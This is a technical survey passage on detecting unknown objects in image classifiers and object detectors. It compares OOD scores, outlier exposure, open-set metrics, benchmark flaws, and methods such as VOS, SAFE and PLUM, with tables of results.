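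OpenMax also creates a logit for "unknown", but computes it from the logits of the known classes. ViM computes it from the residual of the features, which does not depend on which class the object resembles. ViM can therefore miss near unknowns if their features vary in the same directions as those of the known classes.

Müller and Hein's comparison shows how much the best choice of score depends on the unknowns. The table gives the share of unknowns accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of knowns. Vaze and colleagues built the hard ImageNet set from categories close in meaning to the known classes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of wild species.

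| Score | SwinV2-B, hard ImageNet set | SwinV2-B, iNaturalist | Average of 44 models, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 64% | 21% | 53% |
| Maximum logit | 53% | 13% | 49% |
| Energy | 48% | 14% | 53% |
| Nearest neighbour | 82% | 7% | 49% |
| Mahalanobis | 81% | 4% | 43% |
| ViM | 76% | 2% | 42% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 62% | 2% | 35% |

Mahalanobis++ has the best average by a clear margin and was the best method on 30 of the 44 models. On this network, though, energy is much better than the feature scores for the hard unknowns and worse for the easy ones. The ranking on the hard set varies by network. On ConvNeXtV2-B, energy, ViM and Mahalanobis++ are within about a point of one another.

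The SwinV2-B results may also overstate how well every score works. The network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that supplies the hard "unknown" categories, so those categories were not new to it. With Mahalanobis++, a SwinV2-B without this pretraining accepted 40% of unknowns over the five datasets, compared with 27% for the version in the table. The 2026 results on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also suggest that near unknowns remain a problem despite better scores.

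### Outlier exposure

A post-hoc score can only use differences that the classifier happens to have learned. Outlier exposure teaches it some directly, by adding images from outside the known classes to its training. Hendrycks and colleagues minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x')\Big]$$

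The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss, where y is the correct class. The term for outliers is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. If the armchair with logits of 3, −3 and −4 were an outlier, its loss would be 4.34, compared with a minimum of ln 3, or 1.10. Training would therefore push its probabilities towards a third each. The weight λ was 0.5 for images, which had a negligible effect on classification accuracy.

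For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of known images wrongly flagged as unknown fell from 35% to 10%, with the threshold set to detect 95% of unknowns. The outliers were small photographs from the web, and the test unknowns came from other datasets. Liu and colleagues later applied the penalty directly to the energy, pushing it below one limit for known images and above another for outliers. In their tests, this reduced FPR95, here the share of unknowns accepted when 95% of known images are accepted, from 8.5% to 3.3%.

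The loss says nothing about unknowns that differ from the outliers, so the result depends on whether the lesson carries over. Hendrycks and colleagues varied the outliers and found several ways for it to fail:

- **Noise:** when they added noise to known images to make outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected other unknowns no better than before.
- **Synthetic images:** outliers from an image generator raised the false alarm rate for CIFAR-10 from 32% to 37%, while real photographs lowered it to 12%.
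- **Too little variety:** AP rose from 78.5% with 10 outlier classes to 85.1% with 30, then barely changed with more.
- **Easy cues:** in text experiments, outliers that differed from the known data in superficial ways let the network learn only those differences.

Training outliers do not always have to resemble the unknown inputs that appear later. A classifier of house numbers became better at detecting emojis after training with natural photographs as outliers. House numbers look so unlike most images that learning general differences was probably enough. However, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found random natural images uninformative as outliers for detecting defects in manufactured parts, because these defects are only small departures from the known data.

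### Testing both families of methods together

To compare open set recognition with OOD detection, Wang, Vaze and Han ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test. They trained small networks with the ordinary loss, a version of the open set method ARPL, or outlier exposure, and applied about ten scoring rules to each. The OOD tests used CIFAR-10 as known and six other datasets as unknown, while the four open set tests used unknown classes held back from the same dataset or taken from a similar one. A larger set of tests used ResNet-50 networks and the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which has an easy and a hard set of unknowns for each of its four datasets.

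The table shows average AUROC with the maximum logit as the score.

| Training | Six small OOD tests | Four small open set tests | Eight large tests of new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 94.4% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| ARPL version | 95.1% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.6% | 93.6% | 81.0% or 74.2%, depending on the outliers |

On the small tests, the three kinds of training rank in the same order for open set recognition and OOD detection. Wang, Vaze and Han report a strong correlation between results in the two fields, which supports treating them as one problem. Some scoring rules are exceptions. With ordinary training, a learned variant of ODIN had the highest average on the OOD tests (97.2%) but scored lower than maximum softmax on the open set tests (86.2% against 88.9%).

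The order reverses on the large tests. Outlier exposure averaged 81.0% with photographs of places as outliers and 74.2% with images from YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs. (These are the means of the eight published results; the averages printed in the paper are 80.8% and 71.1%.) The photographs of places helped slightly with new ImageNet classes, raising AUROC on the easy set from 80.3% to 82.4%. AUROC fell from 88.3% to 79.2% on the easy bird set, where photographs of places give no information about unfamiliar species.

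Wang, Vaze and Han trace the difference to the distance between the outliers and the test unknowns in feature space. The training images most similar to an unknown were usually outliers in the small tests, but often were not in the large tests. Detection worsened as the distance grew. Replacing the outliers in the small tests with images from the larger YFCC15M collection did not improve on the original 300,000 random images. A larger collection therefore does not make up for a lack of relevant outliers, and finding relevant ones requires some idea of what the unknowns will be.

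Maximum logit and energy have been recommended as the most stable scores, but the large tests only weakly support this advice for unknown objects. On new classes of objects and birds, maximum softmax, maximum logit and energy each averaged an AUROC of 80.7%. The clear advantage was on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of known classes, where energy reached 87.0% and softmax 80.5%. ImageNet-R tests covariate shift, and a score meant to reject only new classes should not flag its images.

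### Setting a threshold from known data

Engineers usually set the threshold using only known objects. For example, they might score 1,000 known objects that were not used in training and choose the threshold that accepts 950 of them. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies this method to nearest-neighbour distance. It computes the distance from each reference example to its k-th nearest neighbour, and classifies an input as out-of-distribution if its own distance exceeds a chosen percentile of those distances.

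If later known objects come from the same conditions, the system will accept about 95% of them. With 1,000 objects, chance can move the true rate by about 1.4 percentage points either way, and with 100 objects by more than 4. Rain, darkness or a new camera can change the rate much more, because they change the scores of known objects.

The 95% is also an average over classes. If 900 of the 1,000 objects are vehicles and 100 are people, the 50 rejections could include 40 people, so the system would reject 40% of people while still accepting 95% of objects overall. Müller and Hein found uneven rejection on ImageNet. At 95% acceptance, Mahalanobis rejected known images from 634 of the 1,000 classes and Mahalanobis++ from 728, whereas random rejections would have come from roughly 900. Separate thresholds for each class would even out the rejections, but they need enough held-out examples of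 every class.

A threshold set on known objects does not guarantee how many unknown objects the system will reject. With SwinV2-B and Mahalanobis++, the same threshold accepted 2% of the iNaturalist images and 62% of the hard ImageNet unknowns, and nothing in the known data indicated this difference. Engineers also cannot use known data to choose between scores, because they can set a threshold on any score to accept 95% of known objects. They need test unknowns to make that choice, and its quality depends on how closely those unknowns resemble what the system later encounters.

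## What a detector does with an unknown object, and how the errors are counted

A classifier labels every image, so every image can be given an OOD score, but a detector can only score the objects it finds. It may miss an unknown object, which then gets no score, or detect it and label it as a known class.

### From image to labelled box

Faster R-CNN, the detector in most of the studies below, finds candidate regions, classifies them and then filters the results:

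1. A region proposal network gives each of many preset boxes an objectness score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object at all. The highest-scoring boxes go forward as proposals. Only their rank matters, so a proposal can have a low score.
2. For each proposal, a classifier computes a probability for every known class and one for "background". These probabilities sum to one.
3. The detector deletes every box whose best known-class probability is below a confidence threshold. Engineers usually pick the threshold that gives the highest mAP on the known classes.
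4. Several boxes often remain around one object. Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

Suppose a Faster R-CNN trained to detect only vehicles and people proposes a box around the armchair and assigns it probabilities of 45% for vehicle, 5% for person and 50% for background. With a threshold of 40%, the detector labels the armchair a vehicle, even though background was more probable, because it compares only the known classes with the threshold. In an image taken from another angle, the probabilities might be 30%, 5% and 65%, and the detector would output no box. An OOD score could change the wrong "vehicle" label to "unknown", but it cannot recover a missing box.

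Some detectors compute a background probability but ignore it when labelling a box. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, explain that background can score higher than the correct class even on known objects, so discarding boxes where it does would lose real detections. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, tested discarding every box for which background had the highest probability. On PASCAL-VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes, precision rose from 54% to 70%, recall fell from 70% to 65%, and mAP fell by about one point. Most of the discarded boxes were false detections, but some contained small or half-hidden known objects.

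### How training turns unknown objects into background

Detectors fail to draw boxes around unknown objects partly because of how they are trained. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning*, point out that a region proposal network is trained to classify annotated objects as objects and everything else as background. Annotators of PASCAL-VOC and COCO, a larger collection with 80 classes, did not mark every object. If a training photograph shows an unmarked armchair on the pavement, the loss lowers the objectness of that region, and the network learns to ignore armchairs.

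Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, separate unknown objects that appear unlabelled in the training images from those that are absent. Many PASCAL-VOC images contain objects from the 60 COCO classes that PASCAL-VOC does not label, so tests that train on PASCAL-VOC and take unknowns from COCO mostly concern objects the detector has learned to ignore. Ammar and colleagues consider absent objects the more realistic case, such as an electric scooter that was not in the images used to train a car's detector.

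Learning to ignore objects also prevents false labels, and Wu and colleagues use this deliberately. They collected about 2,000 images of near unknowns, things that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and fine-tuned detectors to treat these things as background. This reduced the number of boxes that detectors trained on BDD100K, a set of driving images, drew on 1,000 images containing only near unknowns. The count fell from 701 to 133 for YOLOv10, a fast one-stage detector, and from 2,576 to 394 for Faster R-CNN. YOLOv10's mAP fell by about one point.

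By this count, a detector that outputs nothing gets a perfect result. That is acceptable for a system that counts cars, but not for one that has to avoid an armchair. When Wu and colleagues added a nearest-neighbour OOD score to the original YOLOv10, the score rejected 338 of the 701 boxes as unknown. After fine-tuning, the detector produced only 133 boxes, and the score rejected 53 of them. The fine-tuned detector with the score made far fewer false claims about known objects, but it also reported far fewer unknown ones.

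### Refrigerators and elephants

Early work concentrated on the confident wrong label. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, tried to expose it by asking the same detector repeatedly. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. They left it on during testing and passed each image up to 42 times through SSD, a one-stage detector. They grouped boxes that coincided almost exactly, averaged the class probabilities in each group, and rejected the group if the average had high entropy:

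$$H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread across classes. If one pass gives "refrigerator" and the next gives "bed", the average is split between them and its entropy rises, even if each pass was confident.

The main test used 30,000 rendered images of indoor scenes with 182 kinds of object, of which 100 were unknown to a detector trained on COCO. The table counts detections that gave an unknown object a known label. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number.

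| Detector and setting | F1 score | Unknowns given a known label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SSD | 0.220 | 18,331 |
| One pass with entropy test, at its best F1 | 0.227 | 12,638 |
| Ten dropout passes, at plain SSD's F1 | 0.220 | 8,225 |
| 42 dropout passes, at their best F1 | 0.309 | 32,034 |

The entropy test alone removed almost a third of the errors without dropout, and ten passes with dropout removed more than half. But the setting with the best F1 score made 75% more errors than plain SSD, because it accepted many more boxes of every kind. An error count therefore means little unless it is reported with the threshold or a measure of performance on known objects.

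In a photograph taken by a robot on a university campus, plain SSD detected a person and labelled a drinks shelf "refrigerator" four times. The single-pass entropy test removed the person's box and left two of the refrigerator boxes, whereas dropout kept the person's box and removed all four refrigerator boxes. This is one illustrative image, but it shows how an entropy threshold can remove a correct box and keep incorrect ones.

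Dhamija and colleagues were the first to formalise the problem as open-set object detection. Their opening example is a Faster R-CNN, trained on the 20 PASCAL-VOC classes, that labels an elephant "cow" with a confidence of 0.96. Standard evaluation would count this as a false positive but would not distinguish it from a false box on a patch of grass. A detector that does well on a test set with few unknown objects could therefore do badly on a street with many.

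Dhamija and colleagues also compare how different designs reject unwanted regions. Faster R-CNN and SSD use a background class. RetinaNet makes a separate yes-or-no classification for each known class, so all the scores can be low. Detectors in the YOLO family compute an objectness score meant to indicate a *known* object, but the study found that it is also high for many unknown ones. None of these designs limits open space risk, the danger of accepting inputs far from the training data. A background class helps with the kinds of background in the training images, but no training set can sample every other kind of object.

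### Open-set error, recall and precision

To count errors on unknown objects, an evaluator needs hand-drawn boxes around those objects. A predicted box usually counts as a match if its intersection over union (IoU) with a hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Suppose the test images contain 50 labelled unknown objects. A detector with an OOD score gives 10 of them a known label, marks 7 as "unknown", and produces no matching box for the other 33. It also marks 3 boxes as "unknown" where there is no labelled unknown object.

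| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute open-set error | Unknown objects given a known label | 10 |
| Normalised open-set error | The same, divided by all labelled unknowns | 10/50 = 20% |
| Unknown recall | Unknown objects marked "unknown", divided by all labelled unknowns | 7/50 = 14% |
| Unknown precision | Correct "unknown" boxes, divided by all "unknown" boxes | 7/10 = 70% |

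The detector ignored the remaining 66% of the unknown objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* introduced the normalised error because the absolute count grows with the size of the test set. Miller and colleagues based the absolute count on detections, so the drinks shelf contributed four errors, whereas *FindMeIfYouCan* defines it as a count of objects, which would give one error.

Wilderness impact, which Dhamija and colleagues proposed, measures how much unknown objects reduce precision on the known classes:

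$$\text{WI} = \frac{P_K}{P_{K\cup U}} - 1$$

P_K is the precision without unknown objects in the test and P_{K∪U} is the precision with them. If 80 of 100 detections are correct, P_K is 0.8. If unknown objects then cause 20 more false detections, precision falls to 80/120, or 0.667, and the wilderness impact is 0.8/0.667 − 1 = 0.2. The formula reduces to the extra false detections divided by the original number of detections, here 20/100. Zhou and colleagues multiply it by 100 and report it at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of known objects, which makes detectors easier to compare. The result still depends on the test set. With twice as many similar unknown objects, the same detector would make about 40 extra false detections instead of 20, and its wilderness impact would double.

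Ammar and colleagues object that absolute open-set error and wilderness impact cover only one kind of mistake. A detector that ignored every unknown object would score a perfect zero on both. Unknown recall penalises missed objects, but a detector could raise it by placing "unknown" boxes all over the image. AP for the unknown class reflects both recall and precision, but it gives the same score, zero, to a detector that misses every unknown object and to one that boxes them all but gives them known labels.

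All measures based on hand-drawn boxes also depend on agreement about what counts as an object. In *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) see a fundamental problem in a detection task that allows an unlimited variety of unknown objects.

### The standard benchmark

The most common benchmark for OOD object detection, introduced with *VOS*, needs no hand-drawn boxes around unknown objects. The detector trains on PASCAL-VOC or BDD100K. The unknown objects come from images in COCO and OpenImages, another large photograph collection, chosen because they supposedly contain none of the known classes. Every box above the confidence threshold counts as known if it is on a PASCAL-VOC or BDD100K test image and as unknown if it is on a COCO or OpenImages image. AUROC and FPR95 then measure how well an OOD score separates the two groups.

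Lee and colleagues report how many boxes this produces with a standard Faster R-CNN.

| Known data | Confidence threshold | Boxes on known images | Boxes on COCO images | Boxes on OpenImages images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 0.57 | 17,155 | 1,216 | 2,171 |
| BDD100K | 0.40 | 206,339 | 2,382 | 1,312 |

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on this imbalance. A threshold that accepts 95% of the BDD100K boxes rejects the other 5%, about 10,300 boxes. Even if it also rejected all 1,312 OpenImages boxes, only about one in nine rejected boxes would come from an "unknown" image.

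The rule also assigns a status to a box regardless of what it contains. *FindMeIfYouCan* shows an image of camels in which a detector trained on BDD100K draws a "car" box where there is no car and draws no box around the camels. The benchmark counts the false car as an unknown object. If the OOD score rejects it, the benchmark records a success, and the missed camels don't affect the result.

### Known objects in the "unknown" images

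The rule works only if the COCO and OpenImages images contain no known objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* checked them by hand against the PASCAL-VOC classes and found 106 images with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables. The tables had been missed because the annotations label the pizza, forks and glasses but not the table under them. If a detector correctly labels one of these people and the OOD score correctly accepts the label, the benchmark counts an error.

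Wu and colleagues estimated the extent of the problem in the OpenImages part using a detector trained on more than 500 OpenImages categories. It found known objects in 104 of 1,852 images (under 6%), but these objects made up about 13% of the boxes from the PASCAL-VOC detector and 14% of those from the BDD100K detector, as expected of models trained to find them. The mislabelled images raised FPR95 by 9.9 points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.6 points for BDD100K. Any mistakes by the checking detector would affect the estimate, but the manual inspection also showed that the problem is real.

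Unlabelled unknown objects also contaminate the test images used for known objects, which affects the threshold. Wu and colleagues found them in about 9% of the PASCAL-VOC test images and 17% of the BDD100K ones. If the detector labels a camel in a PASCAL-VOC image "horse" and the OOD score rejects it, the benchmark counts the camel as a rejected known object. The threshold then has to be loosened to keep accepting 95% of "known" boxes, and more unknown objects get through.

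They suggest that known objects that look unusual for their class, such as oddly shaped birds, also contribute to high FPR95. On PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages, removing these outliers lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour scoring from 54% to 45%, while energy stayed at 93%. This evidence is weaker because they identified the outliers with a distance-based method of the same kind as nearest-neighbour scoring, and so removed just those known objects on which that score was likely to fail. A deployed detector would also still encounter such unusual objects.

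A score may also reflect which dataset an image comes from rather than whether the object is known. Lee and colleagues tested their own method by placing a box of the same size as each detection on an empty part of the same image. With no object inside, the score should separate known from unknown images no better than chance, an AUROC of 50%. The AUROC was within six points of 50% in three of the four dataset pairings, but reached 73.5% for PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages. Part of the method's 94.5% AUROC on real detections in that pairing may therefore come from differences in scenery or photographic style. Lee and colleagues also cite work by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi in which the advantage of *VOS* largely disappeared when known and unknown objects both came from COCO.

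### Objects that get no box

Mislabelled images make detectors look worse than they are, while images on which the detector draws no box make them look better. *FindMeIfYouCan* reports that, with PASCAL-VOC as the known data, a standard Faster R-CNN drew no box above the threshold on 27% of the OpenImages images and 36% of the COCO images. With BDD100K as the known data, the shares were 59% and 45%. More than half of the OpenImages test images therefore had no effect on the BDD100K result, however many unknown objects they contained.

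*FindMeIfYouCan* proposes a benchmark that removes the overlapping images and uses the hand-drawn boxes that COCO and OpenImages already provide. Its 7,767 images fall into three groups. The two groups for PASCAL-VOC are near images, which contain objects that resemble a known class, such as zebras (similar to horses), foxes (dogs) and laptops (televisions), and far images, which contain other unknown objects. The images for BDD100K form the third group, called "farther" because ordinary photographs have little in common with driving scenes. A comparison of image features from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, supports this ordering.

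The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN with the energy score on the COCO images. The share with no matching box is 100% minus the two shares above it.

| | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known data | PASCAL-VOC | PASCAL-VOC | BDD100K |
| AUROC | 86.5% | 82.3% | 72.4% |
| Unknown objects marked "unknown" (recall) | 24.8% | 9.9% | 3.0% |
| Unknown objects given a known label | 16.0% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
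| Unknown objects with no matching box | 59.2% | 80.3% | 95.0% |
| Unknown precision | 75.9% | 66.3% | 22.9% |

Averaged over detectors and scores, the systems correctly identified about 14% of near unknowns. They identified about 3% of the farther group with scores that use the detector's outputs, alone or combined with features, and about 9% with scores based on features or earlier layers. Near unknowns are usually the hardest to detect in image classification, but here they are the easiest to find, plausibly because a zebra is enough like a horse for the detector to draw a box around it. However, they are also the most likely to receive a wrong label.

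The comparison between near and far is more reliable because both use the same trained detector. In the farther group, both the objects and the detector's training data are different, so distance alone may not explain the drop.

A better OOD score can do little about the missing boxes. On the near COCO images, *FindMeIfYouCan* tried a dozen scores on the same Faster R-CNN. The share of unknown objects marked "unknown" ranged from 0.2% to 26%, but the share given any label, "unknown" or known, stayed between 40% and 45%. Changing the score mainly moved objects between the two kinds of label. Finding more unknown objects requires more boxes, and *FindMeIfYouCan* notes that a lower confidence threshold would supply some, although many of the extra boxes would probably be false.

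A detector can have an almost perfect AUROC and still miss many unknown objects. With BDD100K as the known data and Mahalanobis distance as the score, RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, reached an AUROC of 99.1% and an FPR95 of 5% on the COCO images. But it marked only 25% of the unknown objects as unknown and produced no matching box for almost all the others. Even the 25% may be inflated, because this RT-DETR had trained on COCO before BDD100K, so the "unknown" classes were not new to it.

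AUROC is still somewhat informative about how well a detector finds unknown objects. Across all the experiments, AUROC and FPR95 correlated moderately with most of the open-set measures (absolute values between 0.56 and 0.70). Neither correlated with unknown precision, so a high AUROC does not indicate how many of the "unknown" boxes contain a labelled unknown object.

Another reason *FindMeIfYouCan* keeps AUROC and FPR95 alongside the new measures is that the hand-drawn boxes don't cover every object. If a system marks an unlabelled camel as "unknown", the benchmark counts a false alarm, so the true unknown precision may be higher than reported. Recall covers only the labelled objects and could be wrong in either direction. Zhou and colleagues declined to report AP for unknown objects on PASCAL-VOC and COCO because of such missing labels. They built a second test from GraspNet-1billion,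 a fully annotated dataset for robotic grasping. Its counts are more reliable but cover only the kinds of object a robot arm might pick up.

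## Flagging the boxes a detector has already drawn

OOD object detection checks only the boxes that a detector has already drawn. If the detector has drawn a box around an armchair and labelled it "vehicle", the task is to change that label to "unknown".

Scores designed for image classifiers also work on boxes, because a detector computes features and logits for each box. The results are modest, though. With a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC, maximum softmax probability separates boxes on known images from boxes on COCO images with an AUROC of 83%. Researchers first tried to improve on this by training the detector with artificial unknown objects.

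### Outliers made from features and from video

The method in *VOS*, short for virtual outlier synthesis, creates outliers as feature vectors, which is easier than generating pictures of unknown objects. Like the Mahalanobis score, it models each known class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean and a covariance shared by all classes. Training repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the means and the covariance from the features of 1,000 recent objects per class.
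2. Draw 10,000 random points from each class's cloud and keep only the least likely one as an outlier.
3. Compute the energy of the outliers and of the real objects.
4. Train the detector together with a small network φ that uses the energy to tell the two groups apart.

The network turns the energy E into a probability q that the object is known, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}+\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[-\ln q]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}[-\ln(1-q)]\Big),\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E)}}$$

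L_det is the detector's ordinary loss, and β sets the weight of the extra term. If q is 0.9, a real object adds 0.11 to the expression in brackets and an outlier adds 2.30. After training, q serves as the score for each box.

Choosing the least likely of 10,000 points produces outliers close to the known data when there are many features. With a single feature, that point lies about four standard deviations from the mean. With 1,000 features, a typical point lies about 31.6 standard deviations away, because small deviations in many directions add up, and the least likely point lies at about 34.3, only 8% farther out. Training on outliers this close should give the detector a tighter boundary around each class.

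With PASCAL-VOC as the in-distribution data and COCO as the out-of-distribution data, VOS reached an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for the energy score on an ordinary detector, and mAP on the known classes hardly changed. Replacing the sampled outliers with Gaussian noise gave 86.0%, so almost half of the improvement did not depend on modelling the classes. Training on real outliers from OpenImages gave 90.2%.

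*Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes its outliers from video. Driving footage contains many unlabelled objects, such as billboards and street lights. For each known object in one frame, the paper's method, STUD, examines candidate regions in three other frames, at most nine frames away. It keeps only regions with moderate energy, because low energy suggests a known object and very high energy suggests plain background. It then averages the features of these regions, giving most weight to those least like the known object, and uses the average as an outlier in a loss similar to VOS's.

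With BDD100K as the known data and COCO as the unknown, STUD raised AUROC from 73.8% for the energy score to 85.7%. Adding random noise to the features of known objects gave 83.6%, so most of this gain, too, came from training with outliers of some kind. When the unknown objects came from nuImages, another collection of driving images, STUD reached 75.7%. Those objects may be harder to recognise as unknown, or the score may partly reflect the difference between driving scenes and the ordinary photographs in COCO.

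### Scores based on the detector's features

VOS depends on the energy of the logits, which does not suit every detector. On Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector that scores each class separately, VOS had an AUROC of 54.4% on PASCAL-VOC against COCO, barely better than guessing. In *SIREN*, Du, Gozum and colleagues instead trained the features to form compact clusters.

SIREN scales each feature vector to length one, so that all the vectors lie on a sphere, and gives each class a central direction μ_c. It models the class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian for directions:

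$$p_c(r)=Z(\kappa_c)\,e^{\kappa_c\,\mu_c^{\top}r}$$

The vector r holds the object's scaled features, κ_c controls how tightly the class clusters around its centre, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The detector learns a separate κ_c for each class because some classes vary more than others. After training, the score can be the highest class likelihood or the distance to the nearest training examples. Nearest-neighbour distance worked better, with an AUROC of 78.2% on the test where VOS scored 54.4%. Without SIREN's training, the same distance gave 62.2%.

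*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) avoids the heavy computation of retraining a detector by adding a small network to one that is already trained. The small network reads four layers of the backbone, the part of the detector that turns the image into features. At these layers, a shortcut carries earlier features past several processing steps, which helps preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the training data, can also produce unusually strong activations when the input is unfamiliar.

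To train the small network without unknown objects, Wilson and colleagues altered the known images slightly. They changed every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increased the detector's loss:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

J is the loss for image x with its correct labels y, and ε is the size of the change. The network learned to distinguish the features of objects in clean images from those of the same objects in altered images. At test time, its output was the OOD score.

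SAFE's results varied greatly with the source of the unknown images. With PASCAL-VOC as the known data, it accepted only 20% of the boxes on OpenImages images as known, compared with 51% for VOS. On COCO images, its AUROC was 80.3%, well below VOS's 88.7%. The evidence for the choice of layers is also mixed, as the four selected layers had a higher AUROC than all 60 convolutional layers together on OpenImages (92.3% against 89.9%) but a slightly lower one on COCO (80.3% against 81.3%).

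### PLUM: comparing a box with similar boxes

PLUM, which Lee and colleagues published in November 2026, requires no outliers or extra training. It treats each decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the box covers an object of a known class, and PLUM rejects this hypothesis if the box would be unusual among boxes on known objects.

What counts as unusual depends on the box. Even a known object can have odd features if its box contains few pixels or lies at the edge of the image, where it may show only half a car, for example. Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect with equal numbers of small and large boxes. Known objects lie at an average distance from the training data of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones (the zero point is arbitrary). Unknown objects are on average 2 farther away for each box size, and the distances in each group have a standard deviation of 1.

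| Known box | Unknown box | Share of pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 25% | 92% |
| Large | Large | 25% | 92% |
| Small | Large | 25% | 0% |
| Large | Small | 25% | 100% |

The average AUROC is 71%. Using the same distances but comparing each box only with known boxes of its own size raises it to 92%. A single threshold that accepts 95% of known boxes would reject 10% of the small ones and none of the large ones, and would also accept almost every large unknown object.

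Real detectors show the same imbalance. Lee and colleagues grouped boxes by size and by whether they touched the image border. When VOS accepted 95% of the known BDD100K boxes overall, it rejected 67% of the known boxes in its worst group. Maximum softmax rejected 46% in its worst group.

PLUM computes its score as follows:

1. **Pool the features.** Take the output of the last backbone stage, which has 2,048 channels in a ResNet-50, and average it over a 7 × 7 grid inside the box. Scale the resulting vector to length one.
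2. **Measure the distance.** Compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The means and the shared covariance come from the detector's own boxes on half of its training images.
3. **Find the group.** Assign the box to one of four size levels, with divisions at about 112, 224 and 448 pixels for the side of a square box, and note whether it touches the image border. This gives eight groups.
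4. **Correct for the remaining effect of size.** Within each group, fit a straight line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the box's area, and subtract the prediction.
5. **Rank the box.** Compare the result with those of reference boxes from the same group, taken from training images that the earlier steps did not use.

If S is the corrected score, with higher values meaning "more like a known object", and r₁ to r_n are the reference scores, the rank is

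$$u=\frac{1+\#\{i:r_i\le S\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose the armchair's box belongs to a group with 999 reference boxes, and 19 of them score no higher than it does. Its rank is 20/1,000, or 2%, so a test at the 5% level labels it "unknown". Lee and colleagues report a rank of 0.2% for a giraffe that the detector labelled "horse", and 92% for a real horse.

### The false-alarm bound

Ranking within groups allows a guarantee for each group. For any level α,

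$$P(u\le\alpha \mid \text{known object, group } g)\le\alpha$$

At the 5% level, the test should therefore reject at most 5% of known objects in every group. The proof requires the new score to be exchangeable with the reference scores, meaning that shuffling all n + 1 scores would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls in the lowest 5% at most 5% of the time. The distances do not have to follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution.

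This assumption may not hold, because PLUM's reference boxes come from the detector's training images, and the detector may respond differently to new ones. Lee and colleagues therefore derive a second bound, α + δ, that does not assume exchangeability. The term δ measures how much more often known boxes in new images score low than the reference boxes do. For Faster R-CNN on validation images, δ was at most 5.2 percentage points with PLUM, but reached 49 percentage points when boxes of every kind were ranked together.

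PLUM's measured false-alarm rates were close to the 5% target. It rejected between 0.8% and 7.5% of known boxes in each PASCAL-VOC group, and between 2.6% and 5.8% in each BDD100K group. When all groups shared one ranking, the rate in the worst group reached 20% on PASCAL-VOC and 37% on BDD100K. Grouping by border contact as well as size mattered on BDD100K, because grouping by size alone left one group at 36%.

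Small groups limit how strict the test can be. One BDD100K group had only 68 reference boxes, so the lowest possible rank was 1/69, or 1.4%, and a test at the 1% level could never flag a box in that group. The bound also applies only to known objects.

### Results on the standard benchmark

Lee and colleagues compared PLUM with earlier methods on Faster R-CNN detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone. They reran the published models, so some figures differ slightly from those in the original papers. The table gives AUROC, with the known data named first.

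| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 83.2% | 81.4% | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.7% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| VOS | 89.6% | 85.7% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| SIREN | 88.4% | 87.2% | not tested | not tested |
| SAFE | 78.6% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| PLUM | 91.5% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 97.5% |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every column, but it still accepts many unknown objects. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known boxes, it also accepts 44% of the boxes on COCO images when PASCAL-VOC is the known data. On OpenImages it accepts 29%, more than SAFE's 24%. Small boxes are harder on PASCAL-VOC, where the AUROC against COCO is 85% for the smallest boxes away from the border. PLUM can also accept unknown objects that resemble a known class, such as a zebra it accepted as a horse.

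Much of PLUM's advantage on PASCAL-VOC comes from the grouping. Averaged over the two sources of unknown images, PLUM's distance had an AUROC of 74.2% with one shared ranking and 93.0% with the full procedure. On BDD100K, the AUROC rose only from 94.4% to 96.3%.

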